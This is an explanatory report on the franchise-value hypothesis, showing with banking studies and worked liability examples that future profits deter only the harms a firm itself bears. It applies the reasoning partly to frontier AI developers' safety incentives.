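# Why franchise value protects only against losses a firm itself bears

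## How expected profits make a firm careful

According to the franchise-value hypothesis in economics, a firm that expects high profits for many years should turn down risks that could put it out of business, even if no one forces it to, because it would lose those profits. A firm that expects little profit has less reason to be careful. Economists developed the idea to explain how banks behave, and most of the evidence comes from banking. The same reasoning would apply to any company that has a profitable future and could cause large accidents, including the companies that train the most capable AI models. But it holds only if an accident would make the firm lose its future profits, a condition that a failing bank meets at least in part and other firms may not.

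The profits that matter here are rents, which are whatever a firm earns beyond its costs, including the return its investors could have had elsewhere. Under full competition, rivals push prices down until no rents remain, but a firm can earn them if it has an advantage such as better technology or a market that competitors cannot enter. Franchise value (V) is the present value of the profits a firm expects if it stays in business. Banking economists also call it charter value, because a bank needs a charter, or official permission, to operate.

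Nobody can observe franchise value, V, directly. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, approximate it as a firm's market value minus what it would cost to rebuild the firm today. If investors value a bank's assets at $520 million and replacing them would cost $500 million, franchise value is $20 million, or 4% of assets. Published estimates for banks range from 0% to 20%, according to *Failing Banks* (2025).

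This report also uses three legal and economic terms. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on other people and that the decision-maker doesn't have to pay. A third party is someone harmed by a firm who is not its customer, investor, lender or employee. If a bank's collapse stops payments across a town and a shopkeeper who never dealt with the bank can't collect from her customers, she is a third party and her lost sales are an externality.

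### The gamble and the charter

A bank lends mostly its depositors' money. People who lend to a risky borrower usually ask for higher interest or take their money elsewhere, and both responses discourage risk. Deposit insurance removes most of that pressure, because insured depositors get their money back however much risk the bank takes and so have little reason to check. If the insurer also charges every bank the same premium regardless of risk, the bank pays nothing extra for gambling. Its owners keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds, but if it fails, limited liability caps their losses at the capital they put in, and the insurer covers the rest. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that protection against a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it.

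Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $95 million in insured deposits that pay no interest and $5 million from its owners. If it makes only safe loans, it ends the year with $100 million, of which the owners have $5 million. If it puts everything into a risky venture, it ends with either $110 million or $80 million, at even odds. The venture destroys value because it turns $100 million into $95 million on average. But the owners keep $15 million after repaying depositors in the good case, and in the bad case they get nothing while the insurer covers the $15 million shortfall. The owners therefore end up with $7.5 million on average, more than the $5 million from safe loans, and the insurer loses $7.5 million on average.

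Now suppose the bank has a charter worth 10, which disappears if the bank fails. Safe loans leave the owners with 15. The gamble leaves them with 7.5 plus an even chance of keeping the charter, for an expected total of 12.5.

| Owners' expected wealth (millions) | Safe loans | Gamble | What the owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charter value | 5 | 7.5 | The gamble |
| Charter worth 10 | 15 | 12.5 | Safe loans |

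The bank switches from gambling to playing safe when the charter is worth 5, which is 5% of assets. A bank whose franchise value was 4% of assets, as in the illustration from Demsetz and colleagues, would still gamble, because gambling would be worth 9.5 and playing safe 9.

The same comparison works for any gamble of this type. Let p be the chance of success, G the extra amount the owners gain from success and E their capital. The owners gamble when

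p × G > (1 − p) × (E + V)

Capital and franchise value have the same effect in this formula because failure wipes out both. Demsetz and colleagues argue that franchise value may be more reliable, since a bank's capital rises and falls with the economy, while a real cost advantage over competitors tends to last through a recession. They cite the American savings and loan industry (the "thrifts") as a warning, because it lost both at about the same time. Competition and new mortgage markets eroded the thrifts' franchise value, and rising interest rates reduced the value of their mortgages and therefore their capital. With little left to protect, many owners used fully insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. Many thrifts failed, and taxpayers bailed out the insurance fund.

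The example treats V as a fixed number. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, worked out where the number comes from. In his model a bank chooses its deposits, capital and risk every year, and supervisors close it if its net worth falls below zero. The value of an open bank, v, then satisfies

v = Π + Φ × v / (1 + r)

where Π is this year's expected profit, Φ is the probability that the bank is still open at the end of the year and r is the interest rate. (The bank picks the policy that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.) A riskier policy may raise Π, but it lowers Φ, and a lower Φ costs more when v is large. Under perfect competition there are no rents, so v is zero and the second term vanishes. The threat of closure then deters nothing, because the owners have no future profits to lose. Suarez also found that the bank tends to jump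 from safe to risky behaviour instead of sliding. Small changes in competition or regulation could therefore add up unnoticed until many banks turned risky together, which he offers as a possible explanation for the American failures of the 1980s.

### What the early evidence found

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, set out to explain the timing of those failures. Deposit insurance had apparently worked well for most of its roughly fifty years, so it could not by itself explain trouble that began in the early 1980s. He tested the hypothesis that growing competition had reduced charter values, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. His data, described in a working paper of the same title (Keeley 1988), covered 85 large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1970 to 1986. He found that measures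 of bank risk rose as charter values fell, which left the federal deposit insurance system more exposed.

Demsetz and colleagues extended the analysis to 1986–94, covering more than 100 publicly traded holding companies. Their broadest measure of risk was how much a company's share price swung from week to week. Companies with more franchise value scored lower on it, after controlling for size and for income growth in the states where they operated. They also held more capital, and they made risky loans about as often as other banks but diversified them better.

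These results fit the hypothesis, although they are correlations among banks and cannot rule out every other explanation. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed American banks from 1986 to 2003. They found that charter value restrained risk-taking strongly in the earlier years, when average charter values were low, and less strongly later, when they were much higher. They think tighter supervision and higher capital were by then providing much of the restraint that charter value had provided before.

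### Why the insurer gets any protection at all

The owners in the worked example refused the gamble to save their own 10 million. The insurer's potential loss of 15 million is not in the formula and played no part in their decision. If the bad outcome had left the bank with 20 million instead of 80 million, the insurer would have faced a loss of 75 million, but the owners' calculation would have been the same.

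The insurer benefits from the charter only because a bank's failure both triggers the insurer's payout and ends the charter. Owners who avoid failure for their own sake therefore also protect the insurer. This link depends on how banking law deals with insolvent banks, and it need not carry over to other kinds of harm.

Suppose the same bank could earn an extra 1 million a year by running a payment service cheaply. One year in ten, on average, a fault in the service costs outsiders 50 million, but the bank stays open, keeps its customers and pays no damages. The expected harm is 5 million a year, against a gain of 1 million. The owners would take this deal whether their charter was worth nothing or a billion, because the fault doesn't put the charter at risk. Franchise value can restrain the owners only to the extent that they bear the harm themselves, through damages or lost business.

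A bank that fails bears only part of the cost of its failure. Matutes and Vives (2000) model this in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*. Two banks compete for deposits. Each chooses how risky its investments are and what interest rate to promise, and it fails if its investments return less than the promised rate. Depositors then share whatever remains. The failure also imposes a social cost, K, on everyone else, through disruption to the payment system and through contagion, where one bank's collapse is bad news about another bank with similar investments and can bring that one down too. Matutes and Vives note that the bank's shareholders and creditors bear some costs of failure and take them into account, so K includes only the costs that fall on others. A bank's expected profit in the model is its deposits multiplied by its expected margin, which does not include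 K.

A bank that promises a higher interest rate attracts more deposits but needs a higher return to survive. Matutes and Vives find that, without deposit insurance, rates are too high for society's good when competition is intense and K is large. Under perfect competition, they are too high whenever K is above zero. Flat-price insurance makes rates excessive even if K is zero, because of the same moral hazard problem.

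In their model, insurance priced according to risk makes the bank pay for losses it would otherwise have left to the insurer, and lowers both deposit rates and the chance of failure. Yet rates can still be too high, and a cap on rates or deposits may improve matters, because the premium covers what the insurer stands to lose but not K.

In a variation on the earlier gamble, the bank again has capital of 5 and a charter worth 10, but the venture now leaves assets of 103 nine times in ten and only 60 the tenth time. On average it still loses money (98.7 against 100). The owners take it anyway, because it gives them an expected 16.2 against 15 from safe loans. They would refuse only if the charter were worth more than 22, or 22% of assets, which is above the top of the published range. A low probability of failure shrinks the expected loss of the charter, so franchise value deters rare disasters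 less effectively than frequent ones. The owners would make the same choice if each failure also cost the wider economy 100, because that loss would fall on others.

### When valuable banks take more risk

More recent American data do not show the pattern that Keeley found. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) studied a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that those with higher franchise value later had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. He concludes that his sample rejects the hypothesis that franchise value makes banks safer.

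In *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, an earlier version of the work, DeNicolo’ and Zotova (2022) applied the method to a different and wider sample of 1,136 listed banks, 629 of them American, in 25 advanced economies between 1985 and 2017. They measured franchise value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a bank's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, and estimated how far each bank was from insolvency. The relationship between the two changed at a Q of about 1, the level above which a bank has franchise value by this measure. Above that level, a higher Q predicted a higher risk of insolvency.

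De Nicolò then studied the sources of franchise value by separately measuring two kinds of rent, one from a bank's power over its prices and one from government guarantees. Higher rent of either kind went with higher franchise value. The guarantee rent arises because lenders who expect the government to back a bank accept lower interest than its risk would justify. Furlong and Kwan had already pointed to one source of this rent, the belief that the government will not let very large banks collapse.

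A public guarantee sold at a flat price complicates the hypothesis that franchise value makes owners careful. The guarantee is worth more to a bank that takes more risk, so part of the bank's market value may be the capitalised benefit of not having to be careful. If the guarantee extends to rescuing the bank itself, the owners may also expect to keep some of their franchise after a disaster. A bank whose franchise value comes from low-cost lending operations and one whose franchise value comes from a public guarantee can have the same Tobin's Q but quite different incentives.

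De Nicolò calibrated two standard financial models of a bank and also studied a model of a whole banking industry. The models support the idea that, with everything else fixed, owners with more to lose have more reason to avoid failure. But other things change too. In his data, for instance, higher rents went with higher operating costs, which suggests that banks earning high rents become less efficient. In the industry model, where new banks can enter and all banks adjust, the stronger incentive to avoid failure need not produce safer banks.

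The 2022 version made the stronger claim that, in its calibrations, high franchise value made banks safer only when rents were unrealistically large. So even if valuable banks are found to be riskier, the incentive may still work as described but be too weak to decide the outcome. Such a finding does count against inferring from a bank's high market value that the bank is being careful.

Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014), in *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, describe another way the incentive to be careful can be outweighed. They begin by asking why some of the worst losses of the 2008 financial crisis occurred at firms with excellent businesses. The insurer AIG, one of only three American companies with the top credit rating, lost over $100 billion in 2008. UBS, whose wealth management business returned more than 30% on its capital, lost over $50 billion. Both firms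 had added large holdings of risky investments to a steady core business.

Standard models assume that a bank chooses how risky to make a portfolio of a given size. Martynova and colleagues let the bank choose the size as well. Their bank has a safe core business that turns 1 unit of money into R, so its franchise value is R − 1. It can also borrow X more for a side bet. The bet pays a profit of α per unit with probability p, and otherwise loses everything. It loses money on average. A small bet is unattractive, since profits from the core business would have to cover the losses. A large one can be worth making, because failure costs the owners their franchise and no more, however big the bet was, while the winnings grow with its size. The owners want to bet once X exceeds

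(1 − p)(R − 1) / (pα)

This threshold rises with franchise value, as the hypothesis says it should. But lenders also set a ceiling on X. They worry that the bank's managers will divert its assets for their own benefit, and they lend only as long as honest operation is worth more to the managers than diversion. If diversion yields a fraction b of the assets, the ceiling is

(p(R − 1) − b) / (b − pα)

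and this rises with franchise value too, since a manager with a profitable bank has less reason to loot it. Whether a more valuable bank gambles depends on which of the two moves faster.

In these formulas, the loss to others can grow much faster than franchise value. Suppose the bet succeeds nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and pays 10% when it does (α = 0.1), and b is 0.12. A bank with a franchise value of 0.13 cannot borrow enough to gamble and stays with its core business. At 0.15 it can borrow 0.5, and does. At 0.20 it borrows 2, twice the size of the core business. If the bet fails, creditors, or whoever guarantees them, lose 0.35 when franchise value is 0.15 and 1.8 when it is 0.20, so raising franchise value by a third increases their loss about fivefold.

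The effect holds only if lenders will extend much more credit to a profitable bank and the bank has a large, risky investment to spend it on. Martynova and colleagues think such investments became widely available only from the 1990s, as financial markets deepened, which might help explain why Keeley's older data look so different. They also show that the effect still holds when lenders charge interest that reflects the risk.

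## A calculation of how much harm reaches the owners

In the banking examples above, the owners lost their whole franchise when a gamble failed but lost nothing when a payment service was faulty. Most accidents fall between these two cases. A simple model shows how much of an accident's cost the owners bear, and whether that leads them to spend too little or too much on safety.

Take a firm with no debt and no tangible assets. All its owners have is a claim on its future profits, worth V today. An accident does total harm H, which covers everything the accident costs everyone. The firm owes damages D to those victims who can win compensation. It also loses future profits R, because customers leave or regulators shut down part of the business. R can be anything from zero, if nobody leaves, to the whole of V, if the firm closes. Then

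owners' loss = the smaller of V and D + R

The owners can lose at most V because the firm pays damages out of the same profits that the accident puts at risk. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion loses 60% of its future profits, or $300 billion, because customers leave, and a court then orders it to pay $350 billion. Those sums total $650 billion, but the owners lose only $500 billion. The victims get at most the $200 billion of profits that remain, and limited liability protects the owners from having to pay the other $150 billion. The owners would also lose $500 billion if the victims collected first and the customers left afterwards.

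Economists have long applied a limit of this kind to people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The basic version of the theory counts only a firm's current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports a correction by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who pointed out that the owners of an insolvent firm also lose its future profits. For a firm with capital E and franchise value V, the limit would be E + V, the same sum that the bank's owners stood to lose.

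### What a safety measure is worth

Care means anything a firm spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less severe. If a measure cuts the probability of an accident by Δp, then

- the firm should pay up to Δp × owners' loss
- society should pay up to Δp × H

*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives a numerical example. A precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the probability of a $100,000 harm by 3 percentage points is socially worthwhile because it prevents $3,000 of harm on average. But if whoever caused the harm would bear only $20,000 of it, the precaution would save them only $600 on average, so they would not take it.

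At some point, another precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that does harm of 100. With no care, its probability is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer who must pay for all the harm would also choose moderate care.

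On the same figures, an injurer who would bear less than 60 takes no care, and one who would bear more than 150 takes high care. The injurer's loss therefore doesn't have to match the harm exactly, but a large enough mismatch in either direction leads to the wrong choice. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) states the general result for injurers who must pay whether or not they were at fault: damages below the harm produce too little care, and damages above it produce too much. Lost profits have the same effect as damages here, because the owners lose the money either way.

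### Three accidents at one firm

Suppose the firm is worth V = $500 billion and can spend $2 billion on a measure that cuts the probability of an accident by one percentage point. The measure saves the owners an expected 1% of what they would lose in an accident, and saves society an expected 1% of the total harm. The firm will buy it if the owners would lose more than $200 billion, but society should want it if the total harm would exceed $200 billion.

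In **Case A**, a faulty product does $10 billion of harm to the firm's customers. The firm compensates them in full, but many no longer trust it, and it loses 60% of its future profits, or $300 billion. Together with the damages, the owners lose $310 billion. The firm would pay up to $3.1 billion to avoid a one-point risk of that loss, so it buys the measure for $2 billion. Society gains only the $0.1 billion of expected harm prevented, so the firm has been over-careful.

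The total harm excludes the $300 billion because the departing customers take their business to rivals, which earn the profits instead. If the rivals' products were worse or cost more to make, some of those profits would be lost to everyone, and that part would count as harm. But more than about 63% of the $300 billion would have to be lost this way before the measure became worth $2 billion to society.

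**Case B: harm to strangers.** An accident does $400 billion of harm to third parties, who can recover $40 billion of it from the firm. The firm's own customers are unharmed and mostly stay, so the firm loses only 4% of its future profits, or $20 billion. The owners' total loss is $60 billion, which makes the safety measure worth $0.6 billion to them. The firm declines the measure, although it would have saved society $4 billion on average.

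In **Case C**, a catastrophic accident does $50 trillion of harm and ends the firm. The owners lose all $500 billion. Damages make no difference to them, because even if a court awarded the full $50 trillion, there would be no profits left to pay it. The measure is worth $5 billion to the firm and $500 billion to society. The firm buys it, but would refuse an equally effective measure that cost $6 billion.

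| Amounts in billions of dollars | A: customers | B: strangers | C: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm (H) | 10 | 400 | 50,000 |
| Damages owed (D) | 10 | 40 | any amount |
| Future profits lost (R) | 300 | 20 | 500 |
| Owners' loss | 310 | 60 | 500 |
| Value of the measure to the firm | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Value of the measure to society | 0.1 | 4 | 500 |
| Does the firm buy it for 2? | Yes | No | Yes |
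| Should society want it for 2? | No | Yes | Yes |

The customer accident does the least harm of the three, yet the firm would pay five times as much to prevent it as to prevent the accident that hurts strangers, because only customers can punish the firm by leaving. Shavell and Trout both draw this contrast between accidents to customers and accidents to strangers.

Strangers can still benefit from the firm's fear of losing customers if the same measure protects both groups. Suppose the measure cut the probabilities of the customer accident and the stranger accident by one percentage point each. The firm would buy it, because it would be worth $3.7 billion to the firm. The strangers would be protected as a by-product, much as the deposit insurer was when a bank avoided failure to save its charter.

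### Doubling or splitting the firm

When a firm's franchise value rises, how much more it will pay for safety depends on the type of accident. Doubling V to $1 trillion with the same percentages raises the owners' loss from $310 billion to $610 billion in the customer accident, from $60 billion to $80 billion in the accident to strangers, and from $500 billion to $1 trillion in the catastrophe.

The opposite change is to split the firm into five companies worth $100 billion each. Assume that each can still cause an accident of the original size and would then lose the same percentage of its own profits, and that the safety measure costs each company $2 billion. The table gives the most one company would pay for the measure.

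| Most that one company would pay (billions) | A: customers | B: strangers | C: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $100 billion | 0.7 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Worth $500 billion | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Worth $1 trillion | 6.1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Value to society | 0.1 | 4 | 500 |

After the split, none of the five companies buys the measure. This is an improvement in the customer accident, because the measure was never worth its cost, but a serious loss in the catastrophe, because each company turns down a $2 billion measure that would have saved society $500 billion on average. If V is doubled instead, the firm accepts the $6 billion measure it refused before, but would still refuse one costing $11 billion.

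Neither change alters the firm's decision about strangers. An extra $1 billion of franchise value adds $1 billion to the owners' loss in the catastrophe and $600 million in the customer accident, but only $40 million when the victims are strangers. Franchise value therefore matters most for accidents that destroy the firm and hardly at all for those it survives while keeping its customers. For franchise value alone to make the firm buy the measure in case B, V would have to rise to $4 trillion, eight times its original level. With V unchanged, the firm would also buy the measure if the strangers could recover 45% of their losses instead of 10%.

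The assumption that a smaller company can cause an equally large accident is least realistic for harm to customers, since a company with a fifth of the customers would probably harm a fifth as many. Correcting for this only reduces the loss to each company's owners from $0.7 billion to $0.62 billion, because most of that loss comes from lost profits.

The calculation also depends on whether each company needs its own measure. If the measure were a discovery that all five could use, it would be worth $1 billion to each of them in the catastrophe case, or $5 billion in total. They could profitably split the $2 billion cost, but none would pay it alone, and each would prefer to let another pay. Trout cites such spillovers to competitors as one reason competing firms may do too little safety research.

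A catastrophe at one of the five could also destroy the other four. The owners of all five companies would then lose $500 billion in total, but the company deciding whether to buy the measure would count only its own $100 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI developers in this position. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the future profits of all.

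With three competing developers, the model's catastrophe probability is 75%, which Gan took from a scenario as a starting point, not as an estimate. When each developer counts all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the probability falls to 33%, even though they are still racing. With two developers, each again counting only its share of the danger, it is 53%. The drop from 75% to 53% comes partly from dividing the loss among fewer developers and partly from having fewer rivals, which weakens the race. Rents increase both the loss from an accident and the prize for taking risks, because the profits that a catastrophe would destroy are the same ones developers are racing to win.

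### Relaxing the assumptions

The owners in these calculations are risk-neutral. In Shavell's example, this means treating a 10% chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. Trout considers this typical of firms, but founders with nearly all their wealth in one company might pay more to avoid losing it. If such founders counted each loss at twice its dollar value, they would pay up to $1.2 billion to avoid the accident to strangers, which is still less than the measure costs. They would pay up to $10 billion to avoid the catastrophe, a fiftieth of what avoiding it is worth to society.

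Risk aversion among owners can also mean that a richer firm takes less care than a poorer one. Friehe (2007) compared risk-averse injurers who could pay for all the harm they might cause with others who could not, under a rule that makes injurers pay regardless of fault. Those who could not pay in full may take more care.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, but nobody can measure how much a precaution helps against a disaster that has never happened. If a measure costs $2 billion, the firm facing the catastrophe would have to believe it cuts the probability by at least 0.4 percentage points to justify buying it, while a cut of 0.004 points would be enough for society. Managers with honest doubts about a measure could therefore reject it for the firm's sake when society should still want it.

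Their doubts may not be well calibrated either. According to research that Trout reviews, people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them. Managers have similar biases, although older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to handle such risks better. A firm that rounds the probability of a catastrophe down to zero will pay nothing to prevent it, however high its franchise value.

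Managers might not act in the owners' interest. They often hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. John Downer, in a passage that Trout quotes, argues that this makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Suppose the measure against the catastrophe cuts the risk evenly over ten years, and a manager who expects to leave after three ignores everything later. The manager would pay at most $1.5 billion for a measure worth $5 billion to the owners, and so would turn it down. But a manager whose career depends on one company may also be more cautious than shareholders who own shares in many.

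A firm must also be able to afford the measure. In Trout's account, Evans and Gilpatric distinguish between firms whose main risk of failure comes from poor profits and those whose main risk comes from accident costs. For the first kind, spending on safety brings failure closer, so the firm takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. The second kind may take more care than is efficient because it wants to survive. A company with little money now and a large V based on distant profits could therefore refuse a measure that is worth buying under the formula.

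Firms may also pass damages on through their prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses. Making the provider liable for accidents gives it a direct reason to invest in safety. But the provider may recover the cost by charging higher access fees, and the added cost indirectly reduces safety investment. Either effect can be larger, depending on the kind of accident cost. Because a firm may pass costs on, adding $1 billion to D may add less than $1 billion to the owners' loss.

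Finally, the formula counts only what shareholders lose through this one firm. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* points out that shareholders usually own other companies too, and some of the harm one firm does to outsiders falls on those companies. If managers took account of this, the firm would be more willing to protect outsiders, but its shareholders would have to own about 39% of whatever the accident damaged before the $2 billion measure became worth buying. Diversified ownership has a stronger effect in the customer accident, where shareholders who also owned all the rivals would recover the $300 billion in profits that moved to those rivals. They would then lose only $10 billion, and would no longer want the firm to spend $2 billion on preventing the accident.

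## Limited liability when damages exceed the firm's worth

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages a court could award. The $500 billion firm in the previous section could pay for the accident that hurt its customers, but it was judgment-proof against the catastrophe. Shavell's 1986 paper was the first formal analysis of the problem, according to *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002). Shavell found that how much wealth an injurer needs before it takes enough care depends on the legal rule.

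### Shavell's model

An injurer in Shavell's model chooses a level of care, x, which stands for what the care costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra unit helps less than the one before. An accident does harm H, so the total cost to society is

x + p(x) × H

The efficient level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

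Now suppose the injurer's assets, y, are smaller than H. Under strict liability, injurers pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were. Since this injurer can't pay more than y, it chooses the care that minimises

x + p(x) × y

if it is risk-neutral. The injurer stops spending when the last dollar saves it a dollar of its own expected loss, which happens before care reaches the efficient level. Care rises with the injurer's assets, and an injurer with very few assets takes none.

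Under a negligence rule, injurers pay for an accident only if they took less than the efficient level of care. Taking that level of care therefore benefits them more than it would under strict liability, where care only makes a payment less likely.

In the previous section's example, moderate care (the efficient level) cost 3 and lowered the probability of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, an injurer therefore gains from taking moderate care only if its assets exceed 60. Under negligence, moderate care removes a 15% chance of losing everything, so an injurer gains from it once its assets exceed 20.

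| Injurer's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | None | None |
| 20 to 60 | None | Moderate (efficient) |
| 60 to 100 | Moderate (efficient) | Moderate (efficient) |

If the injurer could adjust its care gradually instead of in steps, strict liability would produce too little care whenever its assets were below 100. The advantage of negligence depends on whether courts know how much care was efficient and can tell whether the injurer took it.

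Negligence does less to stop injurers from taking up dangerous activities. With moderate care, the activity in this example costs society 13 (3 for care and 10 in expected harm), so it is worth doing only if it brings in more than 13. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays only the 3 and would go ahead for anything above that, even if rich enough to pay for the harm. Strict liability would make the rich injurer count the full 13, but a judgment-proof injurer with assets of 40 would take no care, expect to lose 6, and go ahead for anything above 6. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose no more than its assets.

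Society also can't count on such injurers to insure themselves. Someone with assets of $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell found that risk-neutral injurers who can't pay in full never buy fairly priced cover, and that risk-averse ones buy it only if their assets exceed a certain level. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

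### When victims' money pays for care

Care in Shavell's model takes effort but no money, like paying attention while driving. T. Randolph Beard, in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), considered care that a firm has to buy, such as crossing gates on a railway. Money the firm spends on gates is no longer there for accident victims to claim, so if the firm is likely to go bankrupt, the victims bear part of the cost of the gates.

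Miceli and Segerson put this into a simplified model. A firm with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose, so it minimises

x + p(x) × (A − x)

An extra dollar of care costs the owners only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, because with probability p(x) the accident happens anyway and the dollar would have gone to the victims.

This discount can lead a judgment-proof firm to take too much care. Suppose a firm has assets of 90 and could cause harm of 95. A safety measure costs 20 and lowers the probability of an accident from 60% to 40%. It prevents only 19 of expected harm, so it isn't worth its cost to society, and a firm able to pay all the damages wouldn't buy it. But the firm with 90 loses everything in an accident, so it buys the measure because it expects to keep 42 with it (60% of 70) and only 36 without it (40% of 90).

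In Miceli and Segerson's version, firms with few assets take too little care. Care rises with wealth, exceeds the efficient level over a middle range of wealth, and falls back to that level once firms are rich enough to pay damages in full.

The discount matters little for rare disasters because it is only as large as the probability of the accident. If the $500 billion firm's measure lowered the probability of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the discount on its $2 billion price would be 1%, or $20 million. The measure would still be worth $5 billion to the firm and $500 billion to society. Trout notes that Shavell made this point about rare harms. Trout also cites work showing that the discount applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe.

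### Adding future profits to the model

The injurers described so far can lose only what they own today. Evans and Gilpatric correct this in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017) by adding franchise value to the judgment-proof problem. According to Trout, the effect on care in their model depends on whether accidents or poor profits are the greater threat to the firm.

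Suppose a firm has assets of 60 and a franchise value of 100. If it had an accident, it would owe strangers 100 in damages. That would bankrupt it, and its owners would lose its assets and future profits. A safety measure would cut the probability of the accident by two percentage points. The measure is worth 2 to society, and a firm rich enough to pay the damages and stay in business would spend up to 2 on it. If the firm had no future profits, it would spend up to 1.2, or 2% of its assets. With a franchise value of 100, it would spend up to 3.2, which is more than is efficient.

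Suppose, however, that the firm is also close to running out of money, and that every 1 it spends on safety raises its risk of failing this way by three percentage points. Each 1 then costs the owners another 3 in expected future profits, or 4 in total. They would spend at most 0.8 on safety, less than if they had no future profits to protect.

| Type of firm | Most it would pay for the measure |
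|---|---|
| Can pay the damages and survive | 2 |
| Assets of 60, no franchise value | 1.2 |
| Assets of 60, franchise value of 100, threatened only by the accident | 3.2 |
| Assets of 60, franchise value of 100, also close to running out of money | 0.8 |

Doubling the franchise value to 200 would raise the 3.2 to 5.2 but lower the 0.8 to 0.74. Owners with more to lose have more reason to avoid both kinds of failure, and spending less on safety lowers the risk of running out of money. In this example, franchise value increases care only if spending 1 on safety raises that risk by less than about 1.7 percentage points.

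The finding that some firms take too much care holds only if damages of 100 cost the owners the whole firm. If the firm could borrow the missing 40 against its future profits, the owners would lose only the 100 and would pay no more than 2 for the measure. The owners can also never lose more than 160, so if the accident did harm of 10,000, even the firm with the most to lose would pay only 3.2 for a measure worth 200 to society.

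Evans and Gilpatric, who had pollution in mind, assume that spending on safety always makes a firm less profitable. Trout points out that this assumption fits products less well, since customers may pay more for a safer product. Evans and Gilpatric also assume that profits cluster around a typical value. If a firm is instead launching a major new product that will either succeed or fail, its care can rise and fall repeatedly as its assets grow.

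### How firms put their wealth out of reach

Owners can also deliberately reduce what they stand to lose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York's taxis, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Many victims who won in court could collect little, because most cabs had minimal insurance and owners had often borrowed heavily against their medallions. A medallion, the permit to operate a taxi, was an owner's most valuable asset, then worth about $275,000. The loans were secured, so the lender had first claim on it. Owners of large fleets also divided them among many small companies with two or three medallions each, so that a victim could sue only the company that owned the cab.

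In Che and Spier's numerical example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn another $200 by running the taxi. An accident does $1,000 of harm. Careful driving lowers the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%, which reduces expected harm by $100. It requires effort from the entrepreneur equivalent to $18.

If the lender ranks ahead of accident victims, the loan is safe and carries no interest. An accident costs the entrepreneur the $200 of earnings, so careful driving saves $20 on average and is worth the effort. If the victims rank ahead, the lender may lose everything in an accident and so charges 11% interest. The entrepreneur then has only $167 to lose, so careful driving saves $16.70 on average and isn't worth the effort.

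| Loan | Collected by victims after an accident | Lost by the entrepreneur | Careful driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender ranks first | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| $300, victims rank first | $500 | $167 | No |
| $500, lender ranks first | Nothing | Nothing | No |

For a loan of a given size, secured debt leaves victims with less money but makes accidents less likely. However, entrepreneurs choose how much to borrow. This entrepreneur would do best by borrowing $500 against both the medallion and the future earnings, and spending or hiding the extra $200. The entrepreneur would then have nothing left to lose and no reason to drive carefully. Che and Spier propose letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed amount.

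The $500 loan matters for franchise value because the entrepreneur borrows partly against future income. Larger companies can do this by selling investors the right to future revenue. Che and Spier mention "Bowie bonds", named after the musician David Bowie, who raised money this way from albums he had already released. They note that accident victims cannot claim such revenue. Once owners have turned their future profits into cash and taken it out of the firm, those profits no longer give them a reason to be careful.

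A firm can also limit its losses by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary, which is a company it owns. Limited liability normally protects the parent company as it would protect an individual shareholder. Suppose the $500 billion firm moved its most dangerous work into a subsidiary worth $20 billion. A catastrophe there would cost the parent $20 billion, provided that its own customers stayed and no court held it responsible. The safety measure previously worth $5 billion to the firm would then be worth $0.2 billion. Courts sometimes make owners pay, but not easily. In *Walkovsky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case that Che and Spier cite, a taxi business had made each cab a separate corporation, and the court refused to hold the owner liable merely because the corporations had too little money.

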